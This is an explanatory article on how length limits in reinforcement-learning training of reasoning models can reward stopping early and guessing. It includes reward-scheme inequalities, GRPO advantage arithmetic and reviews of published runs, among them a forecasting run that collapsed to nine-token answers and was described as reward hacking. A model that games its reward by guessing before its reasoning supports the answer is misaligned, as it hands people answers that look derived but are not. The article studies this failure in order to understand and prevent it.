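# How length limits in reinforcement learning can teach reasoning models to stop early and guess

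## What is a length limit in training, and why do developers set one?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. Developers train these models largely by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers also set a length limit, which caps how much the model may write in a single attempt.

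Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the model is still working on a problem at token 8,000, the training software stops it, finds no answer and gives the attempt a score of zero. If the model instead writes down a number at token 7,900 and ends its response, a correct number earns a score of one, even if the number had little to do with the work before it.

Such cut-offs can be frequent. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model under a limit of about 8,000 tokens. In the first training steps, roughly 40% of its attempts hit the limit and scored zero, even where the full response would have been correct.

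### From tokens to a score

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called the chain of thought. In *GRPO++*, an overview for practitioners, Wolfe writes that in long chains the model tends to split a problem into parts, find errors in its earlier steps and try other routes to a solution, all of which adds tokens. The models that He and colleagues started from average more than 10,000 tokens per response on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, so a limit of 8,000 is below their usual length on such problems.

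A response normally ends when the model emits the end-of-sequence token, a special token that marks the end of the text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes how this makes training awkward, because the length of a response depends on the model's own probabilities and isn't fixed in advance. The end-of-sequence token has some probability at every step, and training can raise or lower it like that of any other token. The model therefore learns when to stop as well as how to solve problems.

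An *attempt* (often called a "rollout" in the literature) is one response to a training problem, ending at the end-of-sequence token or the length limit, whichever comes first. If the limit comes first, the attempt is *truncated*. The *truncation rate*, which He and colleagues call the clip ratio, is the share of attempts that are truncated.

A program called a verifier then scores the attempt. For mathematics, it looks for the final answer in an agreed place, such as a box or a pair of tags, and compares it with the known solution. For code, it runs a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), whose recipe many later projects adopted, rewards a correct final answer and the required format but puts no constraint on the reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges in large training runs. A fixed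 rule is harder to fool about the answer, but it does not assess how the model got there. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical scheme that gives one point if the extracted answer matches and zero if it does not, plus a bonus of 0.05 for a properly boxed answer.

The reward for a truncated attempt depends on the verifier's rules. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model with a trillion parameters, compared two format rules on a smaller related model. Under the looser rule, the model kept adding garbled text after its answer and never properly stopped. The paper adopted the stricter rule, which gives credit only if an attempt ends with the end-of-sequence token, so a truncated attempt earns nothing even if it contains a correct answer. *GlyphBench* (2026), by contrast, counts a truncated response as correct in its evaluations if a program can still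 extract the answer. But reasoning models usually put the answer last, so most truncated attempts contain no answer to extract.

### Group-relative training

Reinforcement learning uses these scores, or rewards, to change the model. A correct answer to an easy problem carries less information than a correct answer to a hard one, so the algorithm compares each reward with a baseline. In PPO, an older algorithm, the baseline is the expected reward, as predicted by a second neural network that is often about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which saves computing resources by dropping the second network and comparing attempts at the same problem with one another.

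For each problem the software generates a group of $G$ attempts: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, 8 in *PAEC*. The verifier gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The *advantage* of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update then makes the tokens in an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In the standard form, every token in the attempt receives the same advantage.

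When an attempt's reward is compared with the mean of its group, a truncated attempt falls below the mean if any other attempt scored. The update then makes all of its thousands of tokens less likely, including sound steps toward a correct answer. If an attempt ended with a lucky guess, the update reinforces the guess, the working before it and the decision to stop. Whether guessing earns more reward on average depends on how often the guesses are correct and how often continued work would have finished in time.

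The formula also implies that a limit must be long enough for some attempts to finish, or it can't teach a model to stop early. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term reward starvation for the extreme case, when the limit cuts off every attempt before its answer, so all score zero and correctness provides no signal to learn from.

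### Why training needs a limit

Developers have to set some length limit because a model might never emit the end-of-sequence token, as the garbled text in *Ring-Zero* illustrates. But they set limits far lower than this requires, mostly to reduce costs.

Generating the attempts takes up most of the time in this kind of training. Khan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing*, cite earlier measurements that put the share at 80%, and *BatchGen* (2026), which describes a system for running models on large batches of text, gives 60–80%. The computation needed for an attempt grows with the square of its length, because the model refers back to all the earlier tokens each time it generates a new one, as *ZoomR* (2026) explains.

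Models also tend to write longer responses when the limit is higher. Tang and colleagues compared limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and found that responses were nearly twice as long under the higher limit, for a marginal gain in reward. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, ordinary GRPO with a 32,000-token limit used 975,464 tokens per training step on a 4-billion-parameter model, while the rival method with an 8,000-token limit used 174,957. The rival method also puts three problems into each attempt, so the shorter limit doesn't account for the whole difference.

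Memory is a harder constraint. While a model generates text, the software stores data about every earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing it. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, gives the example of a model whose cache needs 1.25 GiB for 4,000 tokens and 40 GiB for 128,000.

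Updating the model after it generates its attempts takes even more memory. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which each of eight GPUs (the processors that run such models) could generate with its own copy of the model, but training needed two GPUs per copy. To reduce the memory needed, developers process the attempts in small groups called micro-batches. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a micro-batch holds two attempts when the maximum sequence length is 16,384 tokens, but only one when it is 40,960. Tang and colleagues had 320 high-end GPUs, but hardware constraints still kept their limit at 64,000 tokens. They expect that a higher limit would have made their model better at mathematics.

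Developers also set a length limit to shorten the wait for the slowest attempt. GRPO cannot compute an advantage until the whole group has finished, and in the usual synchronous setup the update waits for every attempt in the batch. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that the longest response in a batch is 25–32 times as long as the median one. In the traces used in *BatchGen*, which start with 256 attempts, the last eight or fewer, each past 40,000 tokens, account for 30–80% of the generation time.

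Most of the hardware has little to do while the longest attempts finish. Jacob and colleagues measured GPUs idle for up to 30% of the running time, and the loss was 17–40% when they included the inefficiency of processing the last few attempts in tiny batches. A length limit caps this wait, but engineers can also reduce it in other ways. Jacob and colleagues let idle GPUs begin training on finished attempts, which made whole runs up to 1.36 times faster, and Khan and colleagues shrank the groups when lengths became too uneven. Neither method reduces the computation a long attempt needs.

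Developers occasionally set a length limit solely to shorten the model's reasoning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a method, ThinkPrune, that gives zero reward to any response over the limit and lowers the limit from round to round, so that the model learns to compress its reasoning.

### How long the limits are

Limits in recent papers mostly fall between about 3,000 and 32,000 tokens. The main *PAEC* runs used 3,072, which the paper attributes to "computational constraints". *Right Makes Might* (2026) used 8,192. The first version of DeepSeek's model trained under 32,768 tokens for its first 8,200 steps and under 65,536 after that. Tang and colleagues began at about 4,000 and doubled the limit every 800 steps until they reached 64,000. *DeepSeekMath*, from 2024, used only 1,024.

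How much a length limit constrains a model depends on how much the model writes, so the truncation rate, the share of responses that reach the limit, is a better guide than the limit itself. At the start of training, the model in *PAEC* reached its limit of 3,072 tokens in about a tenth of its attempts. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of how reasoning models come to write "wait" so often, about half of a fine-tuned model's responses reached 3,072 tokens, and about a fifth still reached a limit of 8,192.

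### Length limit, test budget and context window

People often confuse the length limit with the test budget and the context window. The *test budget* is the maximum number of tokens a model may generate when someone evaluates or uses it after training. It can cut a response short but doesn't change the model, whereas the length limit changes the model through the rewards. The *context window* is the maximum amount of text, including both the prompt and the response, that the model can take into account at once.

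Test budgets are commonly several times larger than the limits in training. *PAEC* trained its models with a limit of 3,072 tokens and tested them with 8,192, and *Right Makes Might* used 8,192 in training and 32,768 in testing. He and colleagues trained a model with a limit of 8,000 tokens in the first stage and tested it with about 32,000. Context windows can be even larger. They grew from 1,000–2,000 tokens in early GPT-style models to 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3.1.

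A length limit is easy to confuse with a model's context capacity because papers use similar terms for both. Tang and colleagues call their length limit the "response window" and "context window", and He and colleagues call theirs the "context length". *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* uses the term "rollout window", which it distinguishes from the model's context capacity, and doesn't count the prompt. The Mellum2 figures are for the total sequence. So a paper that reports training "at 8K context" is usually describing a length limit, and the model may well accept far more text.

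### Shortening and guessing

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward in training without accomplishing the task the reward is meant to measure. Wolfe gives the example of multiple-choice questions. A model can earn rewards on them by picking options at random, so developers commonly remove them from the training data.

A length limit can encourage *shortening*, where the model's attempts become shorter, and *early guesses*, where the model gives a final answer before its reasoning supports it because stopping earns more reward than continuing. Only early guesses raise this worry. Shortening may do no harm if the model only cuts repetition. Whether early guessing amounts to reward hacking is a separate question.

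Shortening and guessing both lower the truncation rate, and both can raise the reward, so developers can't tell them apart from the training curves. *PAEC* reports that the truncation rate fell quickly from an initial tenth and stayed low, and interprets this as adaptation to the available length. The drop is evidence that responses got shorter, but it doesn't show whether the model finished reasoning before it answered. A model can shorten its reasoning without guessing, by dropping a third check of the same sum, or guess with hardly any shortening, by working for 7,900 tokens and then writing down a number.

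## Why can a length limit reward an early guess?

A model that has written 6,000 of its 8,000 allowed tokens without solving the problem can either give its best candidate answer or keep working and risk being cut off. Which choice earns more reward on average depends on the chance $g$ that an answer now would be right and the chance $c$ that further work would produce the right answer before the limit. For simplicity, this comparison assumes that a model that keeps working either finishes correctly or hits the limit.

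Call the rewards $R$ for a right answer, $W$ for a wrong one and $T$ for a truncated attempt. Guessing now earns $gR + (1-g)W$ on average and continuing earns $cR + (1-c)T$, so guessing pays when

$$gR + (1-g)W > cR + (1-c)T$$

The training software doesn't calculate $g$ or $c$. The inequality describes which way the updates push on average. The updates can reinforce early stopping only if the model sometimes stops early.

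With $g = 0.25$ and $c = 0.10$, four sets of rewards give these averages:

| Right ($R$) | Wrong ($W$) | Truncated ($T$) | Guess now | Keep working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.80 |

The top row shows the common scheme, in which guessing earns two and a half times as much as continuing to work. Taking a point off for every failure lowers the reward for both choices but leaves guessing ahead, at −0.5 against −0.8. Whenever $W$ equals $T$, the inequality reduces to $g > c$, so punishing wrong answers more harshly does not change which choice earns more if truncated attempts get the same penalty.

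The gap between $W$ and $T$ does change it. When a wrong answer costs a point and a truncated attempt costs nothing, working on wins by 0.10 to −0.50. With $R = 1$, $T = 0$ and a penalty of $\lambda$ for a wrong answer, guessing pays only if

$$g > \frac{c + \lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

which is 0.55 for $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 0.10$. The bottom row of the table has the gap the other way round. Continuing then earns $2c - 1$, which is below zero whenever $c$ is under one half, so even an answer with no chance of being right beats further work.

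Some published reward schemes penalise truncation as much as a wrong answer, and others penalise it more. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give +1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for an incorrect one, and they point out that plain truncation penalises an overlong response exactly like a wrong one. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) scores a response over the limit −1, treating it as a more severe failure than a wrong answer, because about 10% of the model's responses repeated themselves at great length. But the penalty also applies to attempts that were making progress, which gives the model more reason to write down any answer before it reaches the limit.

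### The comparison with an exam

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess when unsure. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or a blank scores none, guessing can only help. This argument applies to tests in general, with or without a length limit. A student who would otherwise leave a blank has $c = 0$ and so loses nothing by guessing. A model that guesses in the middle of its reasoning gives up the chance $c$ of reaching the right answer by continuing to work. A tight length limit makes $c$ small, so the model, like the student, has little to lose by guessing.

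Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, also let the model stop by abstaining. Their reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is the threshold above with $c = 0$. They also cap responses at 4,096 tokens and take a further $0.5\lambda$ off any response that breaks the format or exceeds the cap, so a truncated attempt scores $-1.5\lambda$.

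With $\lambda = 1$ and the same probabilities as before, a guess earns −0.5, continuing earns −1.25 and "I don't know" earns 0. Continuing becomes the best choice only when $c$ is above 0.6. This scheme no longer rewards a poor guess but still strongly rewards stopping early, so a model trained on it could learn to give up sooner without learning to guess.

### How guessable an answer is

The value of $g$ depends first on the answer format. A blind pick is right half the time on a yes/no question and a quarter of the time on a question with four options. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind pick is right one time in a thousand. Under the common scheme, continuing to work on a yes/no question is better than a blind pick only if the model's chance of finishing correctly in time is above one half.

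Multiple-choice questions are the most obvious case, but other questions can reward guessing too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes also removing questions whose wording offers a short list of candidates, questions with few possible answers (such as the rank of a matrix) and questions with very common answers (such as 0, 1 or π), out of concern that they teach a model to guess inside its chain of thought instead of deriving the answer. *Teaching LLM to Reason* (2025) removes any question with eight or fewer possible answers. *UloRL* (2025) rewrites multiple-choice and true/false questions as short-answer questions. The problem exists even without a length limit, but a limit lowers $c$, so questions with a modest $g$ start to reward guessing as well.

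A more direct way to estimate $g$ is to have a model answer without thinking. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) dropped every problem that small models answered correctly in any of eight such tries. If the tries are independent, this filter removes a four-option question with probability $1 - 0.75^8$, or about 90%, with random guessing. It removes a problem that a quick try gets right one time in a hundred only about 8% of the time.

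Such a filter measures $g$ at the start of an attempt, but partial work can raise it a great deal. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, asked an 8-billion-parameter model for the least odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$. The answer, 97, looks very hard to guess from the question alone, but an elementary argument shows that any odd prime factor must be one more than a multiple of 16, and the only such primes below 100 are 17 and 97. A model that has got this far can choose from a short list, so its guess has a fair chance of being right.

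Jiang and colleagues print three responses to this question under a test budget of 4,096 tokens. One used the restriction, checked the candidates and answered 97 after 1,478 tokens. Another began the same way but got a remainder wrong, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third tested small primes one by one and was still working on 43 when it reached the limit. None of the three was an early guess. The second response was a complete derivation with an arithmetic error, so a wrong answer well inside the limit is not by itself evidence of guessing.

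The chance $c$ varies just as widely between problems. Liu and colleagues found that more than 75% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to AIME problems ran past 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems. Under a limit of 8,192 tokens, $c$ therefore starts below 0.25 for that model on AIME, even if every finished answer is right.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a training run in which $g$ was high. An 8-billion-parameter model had to pick the better of two research ideas within 3,600 tokens. A correct pick earned +3 and a wrong one −3, and formatting added or subtracted up to 1 point. A well-formatted random guess earns +1 on average. By the stopping rule, reasoning is better than guessing only if the chance of finishing with a correct pick is above roughly 57%, even on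 the most lenient reading of the format score.

Late in the run, the responses grew very long and the rewards dropped. The responses then collapsed to nine tokens, just enough for the format and a label, and the rewards returned to their earlier level. The model had stopped reasoning because reasoning did not increase the reward. Still, a model from this set-up chose the better idea in both orders of presentation for 73% of test pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. One run under one limit is not enough to establish that the limit caused the collapse.

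### Why the reward can rise while answers get worse

He and colleagues derive a formula for the same incentive across a whole training set. Truncated attempts score zero, so only finished attempts contribute to the average. For a problem $x$,

$$\text{expected reward}(x) = p(x) \times a(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that an attempt finishes within the limit and $a(x)$ is the finished-answer accuracy. Training maximises the average of this product over all problems, and it can do so through either factor. Shorter attempts raise $p$, and better answers raise $a$.

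Suppose that 60% of attempts finish and half of those are right. The reward is $0.60 \times 0.50 = 0.30$. Later in training, 95% finish and 40% of those are right, so the reward is $0.95 \times 0.40 = 0.38$. A developer who watches only the reward would see it rise by more than a quarter and miss the fall in accuracy among finished answers. That accuracy also fell at the start of He and colleagues' run.

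The fall in accuracy among finished attempts from 50% to 40% doesn't prove that the model has begun to guess. Suppose the original 60% of attempts finish as before and still contribute 0.30. The 35% that newly finish then contribute 0.08, so about 23% of them are right. That is roughly the success rate of blind picks on four-option questions, but it is also plausible for genuine, shorter solutions to hard problems. Attempts at those problems previously never reached an answer, so they didn't count toward the average. Jiang and colleagues point out that, in evaluation, accuracy among finished responses describes a group that changes with the token budget.

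Their paper applies competing-risks analysis, a statistical method for situations in which different kinds of event can end a period of observation. Here the events are finishing with a right answer and finishing with a wrong one. The method gives an exact meaning to $c$. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a response has finished correctly by token $t$, and $S(t)$ the probability that it is still unfinished at that point. For an attempt still running at token $t$ under a limit of $B$ tokens,

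$$c = \frac{F(B) - F(t)}{S(t)}$$

Suppose that by token 6,000, 30% of attempts have finished correctly and 40% are still running, and that another 4% finish correctly by token 8,000. Then $c = 0.04/0.40 = 0.10$ at token 6,000. At the limit, $c$ is zero, while $g$ usually grows as the work narrows down the candidates. Stopping can therefore become the better choice later in an attempt, even if it was a bad choice at token 2,000 and nothing has gone wrong in the reasoning.

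### One group of eight

Training acts on this incentive through the group comparison in GRPO. Take eight attempts at one hard problem. The limit cuts off five, two end with wrong answers and one ends with a lucky guess. The rewards are a single 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331. The advantages are

$$\frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx +2.65 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx -0.38$$

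for the guess and for each of the others. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gets +2.47 and −0.35.)

The two wrong answers have the same advantage as the five truncated attempts, so a wrong guess is penalized no more than running out of room. If the two wrong answers were also guesses, the three attempts that stopped have an average advantage of +0.63, and the five truncated attempts have −0.38. The update then favours stopping, although two of the three guesses failed.

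The rarer success is, the more strongly each correct attempt is reinforced. If $k$ of $G$ attempts are right, each of them has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. This is 1 when half the attempts succeed, 3.87 when only one of 16 does, and 7.94 when only one of 64 does. A lucky guess is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems that the other attempts could not finish in time.

Standard GRPO scales each attempt's update by its advantage and divides it by the attempt's length. Each token of a wrong 2,000-token attempt therefore gets four times the downward push of each token in a truncated 8,000-token attempt, which discourages short wrong answers. He and colleagues removed this division because it introduces a length bias. In their version, every token in both attempts gets the same push, so the total push against the truncated attempt is four times that against the wrong one.

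Small format bonuses can matter more than their size suggests. In *PAEC*, Yang and colleagues add 0.05 for a boxed answer. If a group has seven truncated attempts and one wrong but boxed answer, the rewards differ by only 0.05, so their standard deviation is also tiny. The standard formula divides by that standard deviation, which gives the wrong answer the same advantage of +2.65 that a correct answer would have received in its place.

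### When the limit cuts off every attempt

If the limit cuts off all eight attempts, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group about how to solve the problem. This is the reward starvation that *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* describes.

Yang and colleagues also work out how often a group is informative. For attempts at a single problem, each with an independent chance $p$ of scoring the point, a group of $S$ attempts contains different rewards with probability

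$$1 - (1-p)^S - p^S$$

For $S = 8$, this is about 8% when $p = 0.01$, 57% when $p = 0.10$, and 90% when $p = 0.25$, the guesser's chance in the earlier example.

A group in which no attempt earns a reward can't reinforce a guess, but one correct guess is enough to end this starvation. On a problem far too long for the limit, $c$ is close to zero, and the only groups whose attempts get different rewards are those in which some attempt stopped early and happened to be right. Over many steps, training on such a problem teaches the model either nothing or that stopping and guessing works.

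He and colleagues leave groups with identical rewards out of the training batch, so that other terms in the training objective don't gain weight by default. For problems too long to solve within the limit, this leaves only the groups in which some guesses happened to be right. They also remove problems that the starting model never solves, which should eliminate many of the worst cases before training begins.

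### Can a model respond to a limit it doesn't know?

The stopping rule compared guessing now with continuing to work and never guessing. A better plan than either is to keep working and guess just before the limit. If a late guess is still right a quarter of the time, this plan earns $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.25 = 0.325$, against 0.25 for guessing now. A model that could time its answer perfectly would therefore have no reason to guess early.

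A model that plans to guess at the last moment may misjudge the limit. If it overruns the limit with probability $m$ before it can write down the guess, the plan earns $0.10 + 0.225(1-m)$. Guessing immediately is again the better choice if $m$ is above one third. So the reward for guessing early rather than at the last moment comes partly from uncertainty about where the limit is.

Researchers studied this problem in game-like environments well before reasoning models existed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a task called Last Moment. The agent (the program that learns to act) starts in a safe state where it earns nothing. It can jump once to another state for a reward of 1, but it loses a point for every further step there. The best plan is to wait and jump just before time runs out. An agent with no information about time can't learn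 this because the first step and the last look identical to it, so the best it can do is never jump.

Their Queue of Cars task shows how having less time left can make a risk worthwhile. A driver stuck behind a slow queue can wait, which gives a 50% chance of moving up one place, or overtake, which gives an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. When the driver is one place from the exit with two steps left, waiting first is slightly better, with a 90% chance of getting out against 88% for overtaking first. With one step left, overtaking is better, with an 80% chance against 50% for waiting. In the experiments, an agent that was told the remaining time learned to adapt its choices to it, whereas agents without that information settled on various fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves.

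A language model is better placed than those agents to learn a time limit, because its input at every step includes the text it has written so far, so in principle the elapsed length is available to it. Pardo and colleagues note that when the limit never varies, an agent only needs the elapsed time, which it can measure from the start of the episode. If the limit is fixed at 8,000 tokens, no longer attempt ever scores, so a model could learn to respond to the limit even if no prompt mentions it. If a developer raises the limit between stages, however, the learned timing becomes obsolete.

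In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) tested how well models track their progress through their own reasoning. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three small reasoning models to predict which tenth of its reasoning a model was in. The best classifier for each model was right 30–36% of the time, against 10% by chance. On responses longer than 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell to 13–25%. Even a 4-billion-parameter model that they trained specifically to report its progress on mathematics was off by 16 percentage points on average.

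These results concern position relative to the response's own final length, and Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that the classifiers may be detecting little more than token position. Token position would still be quite useful for responding to a length limit. The results make a rough sense of length plausible and precise timing doubtful, at least in models of this size. An early guess can beat a late one when timing is rough.

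However, a model can learn to write shorter attempts without any information about their length or the limit. The update can make the end-of-sequence token more likely throughout, or make the model less likely to start another check, so fewer attempts reach the limit. This is much cruder than a response based on length, because it also shortens the work on problems that had plenty of room.

### An ending and a cut-off

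Pardo and colleagues distinguish an episode that ends from one that the training software interrupts. A simulated robot that falls over ends its episode and earns no more reward, while one still upright at the time limit would have kept earning it. They call it a common mistake to score both the same way when the time limit is only a convenience for training.

Their correction uses *bootstrapping*, which means adding an estimate of future reward to the reward observed so far. If $r$ is the last reward, $s'$ the state the agent has reached, $\hat v(s')$ the estimated value of that state and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards, the learning target is

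$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode really ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{if the time limit interrupted it} \end{cases}$$

With this correction, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. When the limit was instead part of the task and the robot could see the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended to gain distance. This is the best behaviour within the limit, but the robot would fall over if the simulation continued for another second.

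A truncated reasoning attempt usually gets zero reward, which treats the interruption as the end of the attempt. Developers mostly set the limit to save computation and then allow far more length in testing, so by this distinction the limit is not part of the task. Bootstrapping would replace $T$ with the chance that the attempt would have succeeded if it had continued. If that chance is 0.5, continuing to work has an expected reward of $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, compared with 0.25 for a guess.

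The correction needs a reliable estimate of that chance, and GRPO has no second network to supply one. The correction would also be wrong for a model that people will use under an equally tight length limit, because the limit is then part of the task and the user may want a best guess at the last moment.

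## What happens to reasoning models trained under a length limit?

In most published runs with a tight length limit, responses get much shorter while accuracy holds steady or falls by a few points. There is less evidence that models learn to stop early and guess, partly because researchers mostly report average length, truncation rate and accuracy, none of which is enough to tell whether a model guessed.

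### Less than half the length at the same accuracy

The model that He and colleagues trained under a limit of 8,000 tokens already wrote at length, because DeepSeek had taught it to imitate the responses of its much larger R1 model. Over the first 100 steps, the truncation rate fell sharply from 40%. The average reward rose, mainly because more responses fit under the limit, but finished-answer accuracy dropped sharply. After step 100, finished-answer accuracy also began to rise slowly.

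That drop could come from either guessing or newly finished responses to harder problems. A test on AIME 2024 gives better evidence. When the model could use up to 32,000 tokens, its average response shrank from about 12,500 tokens before training to 5,400 after the first stage, while its accuracy stayed about the same. Guesses are almost never right on AIME, so accuracy would have fallen if the model had started guessing instead of working through problems it could previously solve.

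This is strong evidence that the model writes less, but it does not rule out guessing on problems the model would have failed anyway. Suppose the model used to write 20,000 tokens on a hopeless problem and get it wrong, and now writes 6,000 tokens and makes up a number. Its accuracy is unchanged and its average length is lower, so overall averages can't distinguish this from a model that has only stopped repeating itself.

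Reinforcement learning usually improves a model that has only learned by imitation, so accuracy could also have held steady because that gain offset a loss from the shortening. The loss was probably small, though. In parallel runs, He and colleagues reduced the shortening by leaving truncated attempts out of the update, and those models were no more accurate at 32,000 tokens.

### What stricter limits cost

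Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, set strict limits on purpose, to make models reason more briefly. An attempt over the limit earns zero, and the prompt tells the model what the limit is. They trained on 2,470 past competition problems, with 16 attempts at each, first under a limit of 4,000 tokens, then 3,000, then 2,000. They then tested the models on four sets of mathematics problems with a budget of 32,768 tokens:

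| Model | Average length (tokens) | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% | 29.4% → 27.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% | 40.3% → 36.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% | 78.8% → 72.5% |

The first model's responses became about two thirds shorter, and its average accuracy rose 0.6 points. But it had learned only by imitation, so it still had easy gains to make from reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR, a version of the same model that had already made those gains, lost 2.5 points. The first model's gain therefore probably combines a benefit from further training with a loss from the limit. Single-round runs on the first model also suggest that a tighter limit lowers accuracy, since it averaged 58.2% after training under 4,000 tokens and 56.9% after training under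 2,000.

All three models lost about 8% to 9% of their starting accuracy on AIME, the hardest of the four tests. Some loss was likely because of how Hou and colleagues chose the models. After each round, they took the saved versions whose accuracy on two earlier AIME exams was within 10% of the original model's and kept the one with the shortest responses. A stricter tolerance would presumably have kept accuracy higher and responses longer.

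The models mostly learn to reason more briefly. Hou and colleagues print responses to a question about the fewest miles a woman can walk in February if she walks four miles every third day. The original model was forced to answer after 2,000 tokens, 453 of which it had spent on understanding the question, and it answered wrongly. The trained model spent 166 tokens on that step, made two attempts at a solution, checked its work and answered correctly, all in about 1,400 tokens. This is only one example, but the averages are also evidence against a fixed habit of stopping early. After a last round of training under a limit of 2,000 tokens, the first model still wrote 5,631 tokens on average on AIME. Either skipped checks or early guesses could explain the lost accuracy on AIME.

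Liu and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model under fixed limits of 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192 tokens. At first the limit cut off more than 45% of attempts, and after 200 steps it still cut off more than 10%. The 8,192-token limit improved token efficiency by 71%, but accuracy fell disproportionately on harder tests such as AIME. They attribute the drop to truncation, since those problems often require long reasoning. Their results show that the model's reasoning became shorter and its ability declined, but not whether it guessed or just failed more often.

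The effect is weaker when most responses fit within the limit from the start. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, for 720 steps under a limit of 3,072 tokens. The limit cut off about a tenth of attempts at first and few later. Average length dropped early on under every algorithm they compared, then recovered slightly under those designed to keep the model's choice of tokens varied, including their own. Accuracy rose over the same period. With plain GRPO, the average across five tests went from 17.8% to 30.3%.

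Yang and colleagues treat length as a diagnostic of behaviour and not as direct evidence of reasoning quality, which seems right. They had no comparison run with a higher limit, and a model that learns to finish its solutions properly will also hit the limit less often. Their data therefore show mild shortening, but not how much of it the limit caused.

*CodeReasoner* (2025) describes a case where the limit was more clearly harmless. An earlier round of training had left a model prone to long, repetitive reasoning about code, and about 35% of its attempts hit the limit when reinforcement learning began. As training continued, average reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8 and responses got shorter, which the paper attributes to pressure against repetitive ones.

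### A collapse to nine tokens

The published case closest to the full behaviour is the forecasting run in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, which trained Qwen3-8B with only four attempts per problem. Responses grew very long and lost reward, then collapsed to nine tokens around step 23,000 and regained it.

A length limit could produce this sequence. An attempt that runs past the 3,600-token limit contains no label, so it scores no better than a wrong answer. As more attempts overran, the average reward would fall, and any attempt that simply picked a label would stand out from its group. However, the team describes the collapse as reward hacking and does not attribute it to truncation. Its curves show average reward and average length, but not the share of attempts that hit the limit.

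In other runs in the study, the same limit did not always cause a collapse. A model first trained on a small set of worked examples of reasoning kept reasoning coherently under the same algorithm. Under another variant of GRPO, a model with the same preparation shortened its reasoning to thin justifications, such as preferring an idea for being "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. The outcome therefore also depended on the starting model and the algorithm.

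The team also tried to repair the collapsed run by penalizing responses shorter than 600 characters. The model then repeated three or four sentences before giving its label. The responses were longer but still contained no useful reasoning.

It is debatable whether the nine-token answers were guesses. The model wrote nothing to support them, but the variant that collapsed was still right on about 73% of test pairs, well above chance. A version trained on labelled examples to output only the label reached 77.1%, more than any version that reasoned first, so written reasoning added little or nothing on this task.

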